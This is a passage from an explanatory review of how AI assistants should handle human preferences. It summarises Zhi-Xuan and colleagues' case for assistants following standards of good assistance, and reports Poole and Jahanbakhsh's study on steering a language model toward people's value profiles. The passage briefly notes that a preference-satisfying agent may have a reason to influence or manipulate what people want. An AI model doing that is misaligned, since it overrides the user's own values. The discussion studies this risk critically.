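Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Kleinberg and colleagues, because they do not assume that a consistent set of preferences underlies inconsistent choices. In their account, people first judge their options by separate values, then weigh those judgements against one another where they can, and then decide. Someone choosing between a lucrative tournament and a weekend with friends may have no fixed exchange rate between money and friendship before making the choice. Sometimes there may be no answer to find, as in their example of choosing between living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

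Preferences also change. If someone stops playing a chess opening after learning that it loses by force, an agent can reasonably act on the better-informed preference. But people also change what they care about, for example by taking up an art form to learn to appreciate it. In such cases, neither the old nor the new preferences are simply better informed, and an agent that aims only to satisfy current preferences may have a reason to influence what those preferences are.

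Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that inferring a reward works for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They would have a general assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of the person's preferences. It would treat its idea of what the person wants as uncertain, and would avoid carrying preferences from one context into another without good reason. When the person faced a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which was best. It would let the person's values change without manipulating them, and would refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

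Developers could train an assistant on people's judgements of how a good assistant behaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already works this way, because the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

The roles of the chess player's three programs explain much of the first table in this section. A sparring partner is judged by its fidelity, and a coach by whether the player improves. For the agent, the proposal gives useful advice for when the record is ambiguous, which is to ask her before she leaves whether she wants to win against her grandchild. But it does not remove the need for inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and an assistant with excellent standards could still be wrong about those preferences.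 Somebody also has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should do this collectively.

### Choosing which values matter

Such an assistant would need, among other things, to adapt its advice to a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested this ability in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They measured 19 values, such as achievement, security and concern for others, with a 57-item questionnaire instead of inferring them from behaviour, or from people's writing as HumanLM does. From a representative sample of 959 Americans, they selected 152 people whose priorities differed as much as possible.

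A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict. For each scenario, a classifier scored how relevant each value was. The researchers multiplied these scores by the importance that a given person attached to each value, and picked the top two. They told Llama 3.1 8B to favour those two in its answers and to give less weight to relevant values that the person ranked low. Another language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The main result is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the scenario.

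| What the model had | Correlation with the person's priorities | Logical quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 value priorities | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Only the relevant values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, with changes to its activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Relevant values, with fine-tuning for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

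Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, although the profile contained more information about the person. The same was true of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with correlations of 0.354 for the selected values and 0.214 for the whole profile. Demographics were almost useless, as they were for many of the digital twins. However, the shorter prompt also included an instruction to play down certain values, and removing it weakened the results, so selection alone may not explain the whole difference. The classifier that chose the target values also helped determine which values counted in the score, which may have favoured the methods that used it.

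The models' answers matched people's priorities least well for those who cared most about power, status, achievement or wealth, and best for those who put concern for others first. Fine-tuning helped both groups but did not close the gap. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default tendency to be cautious and considerate works against the first group. If so, an agent acting for an ambitious player might give advice that suits a more selfless one, and an average over all users would hide the problem.

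Human readers noticed a much smaller effect than these correlations might suggest. In one test, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Choosing the relevant values raised the ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 and barely changed the others. The readers' ratings correlated at 0.48 with the language model's, so the automatic scores are a moderately good guide to what people see in the text.

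The scenarios were synthetic, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to real requests for advice. They found a conflict between values in 25% of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations, so the problem is common enough to matter. But the 152 people never saw the advice written for them, so the study could not check whether it was the advice they wanted. A woman who ranks achievement first on a questionnaire may still want to hear about her friends when she asks whether to enter another tournament.
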